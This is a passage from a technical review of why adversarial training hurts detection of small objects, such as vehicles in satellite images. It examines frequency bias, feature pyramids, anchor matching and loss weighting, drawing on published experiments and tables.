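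### Small objects also contain coarse patterns

The comparison between 1/16 and 1/160 cycle per pixel overstates how much small objects depend on fine detail. An object narrower than one cycle of a frequency still contributes energy at that frequency. A uniform bar 16 pixels wide on a plain background has about 90% of its energy below 1/16 cycle per pixel. A bright vehicle on dark tarmac would still be visible as a smudge after heavy blurring.

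Photographs generally have most of their energy at low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues show for CIFAR-10, so the coarse part of a small object has to be detected against the strongest part of the background. That coarse part may be enough to show that something is there, but telling a van from a roof vent depends on corners, windscreens and other details only a few pixels wide. If this reasoning is right, adversarial training should do the most damage to small objects in cluttered scenes and to small classes that resemble one another. No published results confirm either prediction.

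### What happens in detectors

*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) is one of the few classifier studies that also includes a detector. It tests a RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a feature pyramid, trained normally on COCO. The detector's mAP was 35.6 on ordinary images, 27.5 on blurred images that kept only the coarse patterns, and 10.7 on images that kept only the fine ones, so removing the fine patterns lowered mAP by 23%. The paper suggests that fine patterns matter most for smaller objects, but it gives no results by size, and the detector recognised some objects better in the blurred images. The detector was also not trained on blurred images, so an adversarially trained one, which has learned to work with coarse patterns, might lose less accuracy on them.

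The best evidence from overhead images comes from ordinary detectors. *From Spatial to Spectral* (2026) introduces a method for preserving fine patterns inside a detector and tests it on VisDrone's drone images and on TinyPerson, a dataset of images in which people appear very small. The method raised AP_S by 4.04% and 6.16% for two variants of the RTMDet detector. The detectors that preserved more of the fine patterns missed fewer objects and placed boxes more accurately. The paper attributes these improvements to the preserved patterns, but the new components could have helped in other ways too.

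The improvement in box placement fits one of the COCO results. Li, Chen and Hu's adversarially trained detectors lost a larger share of their AP at the stricter IoU threshold, as they would if their features had blurred edges. This support is only indirect, since adversarial training could also harm box placement for other reasons.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) places a filter in front of an adversarially trained detector to find and mask out suspicious patterns. The same pattern falls into a different frequency band when the object is farther from the camera. If the filter extends to bands that are too coarse, it can treat the outline of a small object as part of the attack and mask out the whole object. An operator who uses such a filter on satellite images would have to set it for the smallest target of interest.

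Researchers have measured how much fine patterns help ordinary detectors find overhead targets. They have also measured the shift toward coarse patterns in adversarially trained classifiers, but on everyday photographs. It is an inference that the same shift occurs in overhead detectors and that it harms detection of vehicles more than detection of buildings.

### Cause or by-product?

The shift toward coarse patterns might cause robustness, or it might only accompany it. If a network must ignore fine patterns to resist attacks, robustness will always make small objects harder to detect. If the shift is only a by-product, training methods that restore fine detail could improve detection of small objects with little loss of robustness.

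Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues favour the first view. They found that putting a fixed blur in front of an otherwise ordinary classifier made it more robust to attacks and to common kinds of image damage. But using too few frequencies lowered performance, and their images were only 32 pixels wide.

A newer study, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), weakens the first view. It examined networks that had learned to match recordings of human brain activity, which makes them more robust without adversarial training. The more robust networks relied less on patterns that repeat every 2 to 4 pixels (a rank correlation of −0.81). The researchers then pushed ordinary networks toward low frequencies by scrambling the other frequencies in some of the training images. These networks shifted much further than the ones trained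 on brain data, but became only modestly more robust. The result doesn't refute the first view, because the networks in the study may not behave like adversarially trained ones.

Attempts to adjust the frequency balance directly are also inconclusive. Bu and colleagues added a module that favours coarse patterns even more. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, from 47.42% to 49.26% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.13% to 82.90%. Zhang, Weng and colleagues gave fine patterns more weight instead and also reported better robustness. If changes in both directions can help, the balance is unlikely to be the main determinant of robustness.

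Masking experiments also suggest that adversarial training is not equivalent to a simple blur. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise in one frequency band at a time to low-contrast photographs and tested 14 people and 76 networks. People were sensitive to noise in a band spanning one doubling of frequency, while the networks' bands spanned 2.3 to 6 doublings. Stronger adversarial training tended to widen the band, making networks sensitive to noise at more frequencies, including some that people ignore. The band remained centred on low frequencies, which is why Subramanian and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues.

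The frequency explanation may also not be separate from the perturbation-budget explanation. Fine patterns in photographs are usually faint, and adversarial training tends to drop features weaker than the budget, so it would drop many fine patterns even if frequency itself had no effect. If so, a fine pattern with strong contrast, such as the edge of a white van on black tarmac, should survive.

### Attacks with coarse patterns

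A network that relies on coarse patterns can still be vulnerable to coarse attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested perturbations restricted to certain frequencies against the best defences from a 2017 competition, which used an early form of adversarial training on ImageNet. At a budget of ε = 16, coarse perturbations fooled the defended models about as often as undefended ones. The main setting allowed patterns that repeat about every 5 pixels and anything coarser, which is fine enough to alter a 15-pixel car. The result did not hold on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to have a wide range of frequencies.

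Adversarial training with PGD is harder to beat this way because PGD can use any frequency. Yin et al. and Huang et al. found that perturbations against adversarially trained networks are concentrated in low frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that networks trained only on coarse perturbations became robust to them, and that those trained on finer perturbations resisted a fairly broad range of attacks. Even so, if the network mainly uses a small object's coarse patterns and the attacker mainly changes those patterns, the network has few fine details left to detect the object by.

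### Image resolution and the best training budget

The clearest evidence that detail size affects how much adversarial training hurts performance comes from work on reusing networks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ImageNet with many budgets, then used their features to classify images from 12 other datasets. These budgets limit the total change to an image, so they are not comparable with ε = 4 or 8. The best budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets.

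Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was responsible. Enlarging the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR images to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block about 7 pixels wide, so the finest pattern in the original, which repeats every 2 pixels, then repeats about every 14. A network that ignores fine patterns therefore loses almost nothing. To test this explanation, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again. After that, accuracy varied with budget in nearly the same way for every dataset. They regard this as support for their explanation rather than proof, because resolution is only a crude measure of how fine the important features are.

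The result suggests that the number of pixels a detail spans in the network's input matters more than the size of the object in the scene. In satellite images at their original resolution, a car's distinguishing details are only a few pixels wide, so such images resemble the datasets that did best with a small budget. Enlarging the image moves those details to lower frequencies, closer to the CIFAR case, but cannot add detail that the sensor missed. The small objects in Li, Chen and Hu's enlarged COCO images already had some of this benefit.

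Salman and colleagues also have a result that seems to contradict this explanation. Faster R-CNN detectors given ordinary training on PASCAL VOC or COCO generally had higher AP if they started from adversarially trained backbones than if they started from a normal one. This should not happen if adversarial training permanently destroyed fine detail, but the later training used clean images and updated the backbone, so it could have recovered the detail. The gains are also in overall AP, which could rise even if small objects did worse. The comparison slightly favours the adversarially trained backbones, because on PASCAL VOC the researchers tried twelve of them against one normal backbone. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) found instead that more robust backbones did worse on clean images in later tasks, though the drop was smaller than on ImageNet.

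## Do feature pyramids explain the loss?

Feature pyramids probably do not explain most of the small-object accuracy lost to adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO, and the one without a pyramid lost almost the same share of its small-object AP on clean images as the two with pyramids. Evidence is mixed on whether a pyramid makes small objects easier to attack.

### How a feature pyramid works

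*Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design that most later pyramids follow. A backbone such as ResNet-50 processes an image in stages, and the pyramid uses the last feature map of four stages, C2 to C5, which have strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. C2 has the finest resolution, but in ResNet-50 it comes after only 10 of the 49 convolutional layers, so it mostly captures edges and simple textures. C5 comes after all 49 and contains much more information about what an object is, but little about exactly where it is.

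The pyramid merges these maps from the top down:

1. A small layer compresses C5 to 256 numbers per cell.
2. The network doubles the width and height of the result by copying each cell into a 2×2 block.
3. It compresses C4 in the same way and adds the two maps cell by cell. The link that brings in C4 is a "lateral connection".
4. It repeats the enlargement and addition for C3 and C2.
5. A 3×3 filter smooths each merged map, which gives the four pyramid levels P2 to P5.

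A two-stage detector then has to choose a level for each candidate box. For a box w pixels wide and h pixels high, Lin and colleagues use level P*k*, where

$$k = \lfloor 4 + \log_2(\sqrt{wh}/224) \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and 224 is the usual width of an ImageNet training image. A 224×224 box goes to P4 and a 112×112 box to P3. For a 16×16 box, the logarithm is −3.8, so k rounds down to 0. There is no P0, so the detector uses P2, the finest level it has.

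The table shows how many cells objects of different sizes cover at each stride.

| Object (pixels) | Stride 4 | Stride 8 | Stride 16 | Stride 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160×160 | 1,600 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 32×32 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 16×16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 15×6 (car at 0.3 m per pixel) | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Under this rule, every box smaller than 112×112 pixels goes to P2. Li and colleagues enlarge the images, but COCO's small objects are still at most about 53 pixels wide, so they all use P2. So do medium objects up to about 67 pixels wide in a 640×480 original. Faster R-CNN lost 38% of its AP on small objects and 27% on medium ones. Many of the medium objects use the same level as the small ones, so the choice of level cannot be the whole explanation.

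Lin and colleagues also measured what each connection contributes. They removed parts of the pyramid from Fast R-CNN, the second stage of Faster R-CNN, and tested each version on COCO with the same candidate boxes.

| Version | AP_S | AP_M | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pyramid | 17.8 | 37.7 | 45.8 |
| No top-down path | 10.9 | 24.4 | 38.5 |
| No lateral connections | 13.3 | 35.2 | 45.3 |
| Only the finest level, P2 | 17.3 | 37.3 | 45.6 |
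| Only C5, without a pyramid | 11.9 | 32.4 | 43.4 |

Detecting small objects depends on both the top-down path and the lateral connections in the feature pyramid. Removing the top-down path cut AP by 39% for small objects and 16% for large ones. Removing the lateral connections cut AP by 25% for small objects and 1% for large ones.

### Two ways a pyramid could expose small objects

The first possibility is that detecting small objects depends too much on shallow layers. P2 gets its detail from C2, which a perturbed pixel reaches after only ten layers. That leaves little processing to separate the object from the perturbation.

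The other possibility is contamination from above. Three doublings turn one C5 cell into an 8×8 block of P2 cells, and a 16×16 object covers only 16 of those 64 cells. If an attack corrupts the C5 cell, it shifts most or all of the object's cells together. The attacker can also reach that cell from far away, because it responds to a region hundreds of pixels wide. A region 400 pixels wide contains 160,000 pixels, 625 times as many as the object. (The pixels near the centre usually have the most influence, so the attacker's real advantage is smaller than that.)

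### A detector without a pyramid

DN-DETR, the third detector in the COCO experiments, uses a single feature map. In detectors of this family, that map is normally C5, with a stride of 32. DN-DETR therefore has no top-down path, lateral connections or fine level. If the pyramid were the main problem, adversarial training should have done less harm to its detection of small objects.

DN-DETR lost 36% of its clean AP on small objects, about as much as Faster R-CNN and FCOS, which each lost 38%. The gap between small and large objects was also similar. The share of AP kept on small objects divided by the share kept on large objects was 0.81 for DN-DETR, 0.80 for Faster R-CNN and 0.83 for FCOS.

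The same calculation for Lin and colleagues' version without lateral connections gives 0.76. Adversarial training therefore harmed detection of small objects, relative to large ones, nearly as much as removing those connections did. DN-DETR shows the same pattern even though it has no lateral connections, so the loss does not seem to depend on adversarial training making them useless.

The comparison has weaknesses. DN-DETR starts from a lower AP on small objects (19.4, against 24.3 and 26.4), so the small objects it finds are presumably the easier ones. It also differs from the other two in its transformer and in how it outputs boxes. A cleaner experiment would adversarially train the same detector with and without a pyramid, but no one appears to have published that experiment.

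DN-DETR is also a better test of the shallow-layer explanation than of contamination. It doesn't use early feature maps directly, so direct use of them can't explain its losses. But it depends entirely on coarse features, so an attack that corrupts them would harm it even without a top-down path.

### Does the pyramid stop helping under attack?

Li and colleagues suspect that feature pyramids explain the loss, because designs meant to help small objects, such as multi-scale features, may stop working properly under attack. All three adversarially trained detectors scored only 5 to 7 AP on small objects under strong attacks.

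Their results partly support this. With normal training and clean images, Faster R-CNN and FCOS led DN-DETR on small objects by 4.9 and 7.0 points. After adversarial training, they led by 2.5 and 3.9 points on clean images, but by only 0.3 and 1.1 under the attack on the classification loss. Under the combined attack, they led by 1.3 and 1.1 points, but this was 22–27% above DN-DETR's score of 4.9, similar to their 20–31% lead on clean images after adversarial training.

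The case for blaming the feature pyramid is stronger with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone. The table shows AP on small objects after adversarial training and, in brackets, the share of clean AP retained under each attack.

| Detector with ConvNeXt-T | Clean | Classification attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.3 | 7.4 (38%) | 8.1 (42%) |
| FCOS | 20.1 | 8.6 (43%) | 7.7 (38%) |
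| DN-DETR | 13.4 | 7.1 (53%) | 5.9 (44%) |

With the newer backbone, DN-DETR kept clearly more of its small-object accuracy under the classification attack than either pyramid detector. With ResNet-50 the difference was smaller, at 42% against 37% and 39%. DN-DETR's higher share partly reflects its low clean score, which rose only from 12.5 to 13.4 with the newer backbone, while the other two gained about four points each. Both pyramid detectors still had higher AP on small objects than DN-DETR under every attack.

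Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that attacks work mainly through features computed before the pyramid. They built perturbations against one detector and tested them on others. The perturbations transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone but had different detection parts, which include the pyramid, than between detectors with different backbones.

### Robustness starts in the early layers

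Li and colleagues tested which part of a backbone matters most, using a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100). They split it by depth into two parts with about the same number of weights, adversarially trained one part while keeping the other fixed, and attacked the result with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 4.

| Part with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
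| Shallow | 80.6% | 38.6% |
| Deep | 76.2% | 9.9% |

Training the shallow part gave much better robustness and higher clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation growing as it passes through the network. If the early layers let it through, it is already large when it reaches the later ones, so training only those later layers does not help much.

The "shallow" part, however, includes the layers that produce C2, C3 and C4. Nearly two-thirds of ResNet-50's weights are in its last stage, so an equal split must fall at or inside that stage. The experiment shows that robustness has to begin before the last stage, but it can't show how much depends on the ten layers up to C2, which hold only about 1% of the weights.

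Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided classifiers more finely, into six modules, and retrained some of them while freezing the rest. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made a network robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. In a ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images eliminated its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy.

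Later modules mattered more in larger photographs, which Siddiqui and Breuel attribute to objects filling more of the image. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered, but a network without adversarial training in its first two modules was still not very robust. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019), which adds adversarial noise to a classifier's hidden layers, also found that shallow layers matter more than deep ones.

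These results suggest a version of the shallow-layer explanation that does not depend on a feature pyramid. Adversarial training has to change the early layers, and every detector builds its small-object features from their output. If the early layers discard fine detail, later layers can still recognise a large object by combining the many cells it covers. A 16-pixel object covers one cell at stride 16 and a quarter of a cell at stride 32, so they have almost nothing to combine. This would affect DN-DETR as much as the pyramid detectors, which fits the COCO results. The explanation is still an inference, because the experiments on separate layers all used classifiers and did not measure accuracy by object size.

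Li and colleagues' training recipe may add to the problem. It starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone and trains it at a tenth of the normal learning rate. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 was 69.7 at this rate, 54.2 at the full rate, and 64.5 with the backbone frozen. The slow rate works best overall, but it leaves the early layers close to what they learned from ImageNet's much larger objects.

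Siddiqui and Breuel's work also gives some support to the idea that a pyramid's coarse levels contaminate its finest one. In a ResNet-50 classifier, attacked and clean images already produced different features after the first block. After the fourth, the two sets hardly overlapped, and the difference seemed to extend to features of the background. The coarse maps that a pyramid adds to its finest level are therefore probably the most disturbed ones in an undefended detector. But adversarial training brought the two sets back together, so the contamination should be much weaker in an adversarially trained detector.

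### The top-down path and tiny objects

Studies of tiny objects in clean images show that the top-down path can do harm even without an attacker. Gong, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Fusion Factor in FPN for Tiny Object Detection*, put a weight α on the coarse map before the addition:

$$P_i = f_{\text{layer}}\big(f_{\text{inner}}(C_i) + \alpha \cdot f_{\text{upsample}}(P'_{i+1})\big)$$

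Here $f_{\text{inner}}$ compresses the backbone's map, $f_{\text{upsample}}$ enlarges the coarser map, and $f_{\text{layer}}$ is the final filter. An ordinary pyramid has α = 1. On TinyPerson, where people average about 18 pixels, accuracy rose as α increased from zero, then fell before α reached 1. The best single rule was to set α to the number of objects on the coarser level divided by the number on the finer one, which raised a RetinaNet's AP50 on tiny people from 46.56 to 48.34.

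Detection performance on COCO was insensitive to α unless α was zero, but it became sensitive when Gong and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter or an eighth of their size. They attributed this to the absolute size of the objects and argued that, during training, the top-down path makes each layer learn from the errors of other levels as well as its own. With tiny objects, they argued, the levels compete for layers that have little information to learn from.

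The gain is about 4% of the starting score, far less than the 36–38% of small-object AP lost to adversarial training on COCO. Poor weighting of the coarse map could therefore explain only a small part of the loss, unless attacks or adversarial training make that weighting much more harmful. Nobody appears to have varied α in an adversarially trained detector. If contamination from the coarse map is important, the best α should be lower in such a detector than in a normally trained one.

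Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Look One-level Feature*, argue that a pyramid helps mostly by dividing objects by size among its levels, rather than by merging maps. On COCO, a RetinaNet with all its levels built from C5 alone came within 1 mAP of the full pyramid, while versions that predicted every object from a single level lost more than 12 mAP. But an overall average can hide what happens to small objects. Lin and colleagues' version without lateral connections, which also takes its features from C5 alone, lost only 2.6 AP overall but a quarter of its AP on small objects.

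This design has the most trouble with overhead images. In *HS-FPN*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that repeatedly enlarging coarse feature maps shifts their features by a few pixels, so they no longer line up with tiny objects in the finer maps. Their pyramid lets each fine cell draw on a wider area of the coarse map and gives more weight to fine patterns. On AI-TOD, the tiny-object dataset that Xu and colleagues relabelled as AI-TOD-v2, it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 18.3 to 20.3 and that of Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several steps, from 20.2 to 23.6.

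Giving fine patterns more weight could backfire in an adversarially trained detector, whose backbone may have learned to ignore them. Even for ordinary detectors, researchers disagree on which patterns to remove. *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025) argues that noisy coarse patterns in the pyramid's lowest levels obscure small objects. *SET* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead smooths away fine patterns in the background, and it also improved accuracy on AI-TOD.

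A dataset of tiny objects can leave the coarse levels poorly trained as well. According to Liu and Cui (2025), levels P5 and P6 often have no objects to learn from in such data, so their features get no direct training signal. Gong and colleagues suggest that P5 still learns indirectly, through the top-down path. Either way, adversarial training on satellite images would have few large objects to make the coarse levels robust, and P5 would still feed into the level that detects the vehicles.

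### Training and attacking single levels

Perturbing one pyramid level at a time and measuring the damage by object size would separate the two explanations most directly, but no published study appears to have done this. The nearest work is a component of *SET* that, during training, finds the small change to each pyramid level's features that most increases the classification loss, and trains the detector to classify correctly despite it. On clean COCO images, this raised an FCOS detector's AP from 36.4 to 37.0. AP rose most in relative terms on tiny objects, from 19.6 to 20.3, and rose from 43.6 to 44.0 on medium ones.

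Adversarial training on pixels had the opposite effect on small objects. The damage may happen in the backbone, before the pyramid begins, since perturbing the pyramid's features did no harm. But Sun and colleagues designed their perturbations to make tiny objects stand out rather than to defend against an attacker, and the perturbations may have been much milder than a PGD attack at ε = 4.

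## Do box matching and training losses add to the gap?

Box matching and training losses may widen the detection gap between small and large objects, but no published study appears to have measured this in an adversarially trained detector. In ordinary training, they clearly make small objects harder to detect. When a small box is off by a few pixels, it loses most of its overlap with the object, which affects both the detector's score and the examples it learns from.

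### How far a box can slip

If a predicted box is a square of the right size, with sides of s pixels, but sits d pixels too far right and d too low, its IoU with the true box is:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(s-d)^2}{2s^2-(s-d)^2}$$

If a predicted 16-pixel box is shifted 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically from the true box, the two overlap in 12 × 12 = 144 pixels and together cover 368, so the IoU is 0.39. The same shift gives a 160-pixel box an IoU of 0.91. The table also shows how many of COCO's ten IoU thresholds each box passes.

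| Slip in each direction | 16-pixel box: IoU | Thresholds passed | 160-pixel box: IoU | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.78 | 6 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 2 pixels | 0.62 | 3 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 3 pixels | 0.49 | 0 | 0.93 | 9 |
| 4 pixels | 0.39 | 0 | 0.91 | 9 |

If adversarial training increased the error from 2 pixels to 3, the small box would fail every IoU threshold and the large one would fail one more. But errors may grow with object size. A shift of 10% of the box's width lowers IoU by the same amount at any size. Under the box attack on COCO, two of the three detectors kept nearly the same share of AP on small objects as on large ones.

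The same sensitivity affects non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Two 16-pixel boxes offset by 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically survive the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, so one car can produce two detections. This may be why attacked detectors drew several boxes near the same car in Li, Fang and colleagues' overhead images.

### Which boxes the detector learns from

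Training a detector requires a rule for which of its many candidate boxes count as correct. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, the candidates are anchors, template boxes laid out across the image. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, and a negative example, meaning background, if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Training ignores anchors in between. Because some objects have no anchor above 0.7, the rule also counts the anchor that best overlaps each object as positive, though some versions require its IoU to be at least 0.3.

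The smallest anchors in a common setup cover 32×32 pixels. A 16×16 object centred in one has an IoU of 256/1,024, or 0.25, and the 15×6-pixel car has an IoU of at most 0.09. Both are below the 0.3 minimum, so neither object gives the detector a positive example, and the anchors around them count as background.

In *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019), Kisantal, Wojna and colleagues counted the matches on COCO for Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. Their version of the rule had no minimum, so every object had at least one match.

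| Object size | Share of objects | Share of matched anchors | Matched anchors per object | Average IoU of best anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 41% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| medium | 34% | 26% | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| large | 24% | 44% | 2.54 | 0.66 |

Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.72 positive anchors per object in AI-TOD, where the objects are much smaller, so at least 28% of the objects must have had none.

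Detectors without anchors have a milder form of the problem. FCOS treats a feature-map cell as a positive example if its centre falls inside a true box. With a stride of 8, about a quarter of 15×6-pixel cars contain no cell centre, depending on where they lie on the grid. In *RFLA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated the matching for objects of up to 64 pixels at random positions and found that tiny objects got the fewest positive examples in detectors with and without anchors. Adding a feature map with a stride of 4 raised FCOS's AP on AI-TOD from 12.6 to 15.4.

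### What better matching gains

Wang and colleagues replaced IoU with a measure that changes more gradually. They treat each box as a Gaussian blob with its centre at the centre of the box and standard deviations of half the width and half the height. The Wasserstein distance W between two such blobs is the straight-line distance between their lists of centre coordinates and half-sides, which they convert to a score between 0 and 1:

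$$\text{NWD} = e^{-W/C}$$

C is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to 12.8 pixels, the average object size in AI-TOD. For two boxes of equal size, W is the distance between their centres. A shift of 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically gives a score of 0.64 for both the 16-pixel box and the 160-pixel one. The 16×16 object inside the 32×32 anchor scores 0.41 instead of 0.25, enough to give it a match. Lowering the IoU threshold would also add matches, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked less well.

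Xu and colleagues dropped the threshold instead. For each object, they rank the feature-map cells by how closely the image region that each cell responds to fits the object, and take the best three as positive examples, however poor the fit. A second pass with slightly smaller regions adds another cell if one is still free. The table shows the AP of a Faster R-CNN on AI-TOD with each matching method. Wang and colleagues' version also uses the new measure in the first stage's box loss and non-maximum suppression.

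| Matching method | All objects | 2–8 pixels | 8–16 pixels | 16–32 pixels | 32–64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 11.1 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 23.3 | 33.6 |
| Wasserstein distance | 17.8 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 34.3 |
| Ranked cells (*RFLA*) | 21.1 | 9.5 | 21.2 | 26.1 | 31.5 |

Almost all of the gain was on objects under 16 pixels, and ranking the cells slightly lowered AP on the largest objects. Most of the gain came from the matching. Wang and colleagues raised AP to 17.3 by changing only the first stage's matching, compared with 11.9 by changing only its non-maximum suppression and 12.1 by changing only its box loss.

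These experiments used ordinary training and clean images, so they explain why tiny objects start from a low AP but don't show that adversarial training lowers it further. Anchor matching depends only on the positions of the anchors and the true boxes, so a perturbation cannot change it, and a normally trained detector has the same disadvantage.

Adversarial training could still make matching worse in the second stage of Faster R-CNN, where the candidates are boxes that the first stage has predicted. If those boxes become less precise, small objects lose matches first, because a shift of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically takes a 16-pixel box below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The box loss can also fail on small objects. As Wang and colleagues point out, a loss based on plain IoU doesn't indicate which way to move a predicted box that no longer overlaps the true one, and a 6-pixel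 shift across a 6-pixel-wide car is enough to remove the overlap.

When a car is unmatched and an anchor over it counts as background, the perturbation that maximises the loss raises the anchor's object score, and training then pushes the score down. Adversarial training could therefore teach a detector to ignore evidence of the cars it should find. Nobody appears to have tested for this effect.

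DN-DETR's results are evidence against matching as the main cause. Detectors in this family match each true object to one prediction, whatever the object's size, so large objects don't get extra matches. DN-DETR still lost a much larger share of its AP on small objects than on large ones, as did the other two detectors.

### Which objects shape the perturbation

The perturbations used in adversarial training maximise a loss that sums terms over the matched boxes, so an object with more matches contributes more terms. With Kisantal and colleagues' averages, the large object would contribute 72% of the positive terms in an image of one small and one large object. The difference can be much larger in FCOS, where at a stride of 8 a 60-pixel object contains about 56 cell centres and a 16-pixel object contains 4.

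Large objects may therefore dominate the search for a perturbation, so that small objects face weaker attacks in training than in a test aimed at them. This is a hypothesis, and the mechanism is less direct than it looks because PGD uses only the direction of the gradient at each pixel. A pixel that affects only the small object moves the full step in the harmful direction, however many loss terms the large object has.

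An object with more matches can dominate the attack at pixels that affect both objects. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the loss on the small object's only match by 1 and lowers the loss on each of the large object's three matches by 0.5. The total loss falls by 0.5, so PGD darkens the pixel to raise the total, which makes the small object easier to detect. If both objects had one match, PGD would brighten the pixel. These conflicts should be more common in crowded scenes than around an isolated vehicle.

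*Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) explains that small objects also produce larger box losses on average, but that their smaller number of positive examples offsets this. With a loss of 1 − IoU, a shift of 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically gives a loss of 0.61 on a 16-pixel box and 0.09 on a 160-pixel one, so one small match adds as much to the total as six or seven large ones.

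The most closely related measurement suggests that the two effects roughly cancel out. *On the Importance of Large Objects in CNN Based Object Detection Algorithms* (Ben Saad, Facciolo and Davy, 2023) compared the sizes of the weight gradients that large and small objects produced in a YOLOv5 detector trained on COCO, and found that the ratio stayed around 1. But these were weight gradients from ordinary training, whereas an adversarial perturbation follows the gradients for the pixels.

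Evidence from research on attacks is also mixed. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that many attacks concentrate on objects with many candidate boxes and miss the rest, and they designed an attack that targets a fixed number of boxes per object. But in one of their example images, an image-wide attack put a lot of its perturbation on a small car. They did not report results by object size.

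### Balancing the loss by class

The closest test of domination in adversarial training concerns classes instead of sizes. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noticed that attacks on the total loss left some objects in an image correctly detected. They blamed individual objects whose loss grew very large and classes with many objects in the image. Their remedy caps the class loss and box loss of each matched box, averages them within each class, and then averages over the classes:

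$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\hat{l}_{\text{cls}} + \hat{l}_{\text{reg}}\big)$$

Here C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of matched boxes in class c, and the hats mark the capped losses. They used this loss both to build the perturbations and to train the detector.

On COCO, their SSD detector had an AP50 of 23.7 on clean images. Under attacks with ε = 8, it scored 14.2 when the attack targeted the class loss and 15.5 when it targeted the box loss. Their fast version of Zhang and Wang's method scored 24.2, 13.0 and 13.4 on the same three tests. Capping the losses without balancing the classes gave 21.1, 10.0 and 14.0, so the gain on COCO came from balancing. On PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes, balancing gave no improvement over capping alone.

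Li, Chen and Hu later repeated the VOC comparison with finer PGD steps. Starting from an ordinary backbone, class-balanced training scored within about a point of plain adversarial training on both SSD and Faster R-CNN. With an adversarially pre-trained backbone, it raised SSD's AP50 under the class attack from 25.2 to 27.7 but did not change Faster R-CNN's 32.2. The gain on COCO, where class balance should matter more, has not been retested in this way.

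Balancing classes also doesn't necessarily balance sizes. Suppose an image of a harbour contains one ship with 10 matched boxes and 20 cars with one each. In the plain sum, each car has a thirtieth of the weight. Class balancing splits the weight equally between the ship and the cars, so each car's share falls to a fortieth. If there were only one car, its share would rise from an eleventh to a half. Class balancing therefore helps a rare small vehicle but can reduce the weight of each small object in a full car park.

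### Why not simply give small objects more weight?

If small objects contribute too little to the loss, one remedy is to give them more weight. Kisantal and colleagues did this indirectly by showing images with small objects to the detector three times as often. AP on small objects rose from 16.7 to 17.7, while AP on large objects fell from 39.3 to 38.2.

Ben Saad and colleagues did the opposite and got larger gains. They multiplied each object's loss by the logarithm of its box area, which gives a 160-pixel object about 1.8 times the weight of a 16-pixel one. This change improved four detectors on both small and large objects in COCO.

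| Detector | AP on small objects, equal weights | AP on small objects, log-area weights | AP on large objects, equal weights | AP on large objects, log-area weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 22.3 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| DETR | 31.2 | 33.1 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| InternImage-T | 30.9 | 33.2 | 67.4 | 71.4 |

Their explanation is that large objects teach the network features useful at every size. To test it, they first trained YOLOv5 on only some of the objects, then froze its early part and trained the rest on all objects. AP on small objects was 27.1 when the first step used only large objects and 25.3 when it used only small and medium ones. The log-area weights also had their strongest effect on the network's first block, and in classifiers, early layers matter most for robustness.

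This supports only a modest preference for large objects. Weights proportional to the square root of the area cut YOLOv5's overall AP from 37.2 to 24.3, and weights proportional to the area itself cut it to 21.7. The experiments also used ordinary training on a dataset with plenty of large objects, which many satellite archives lack.

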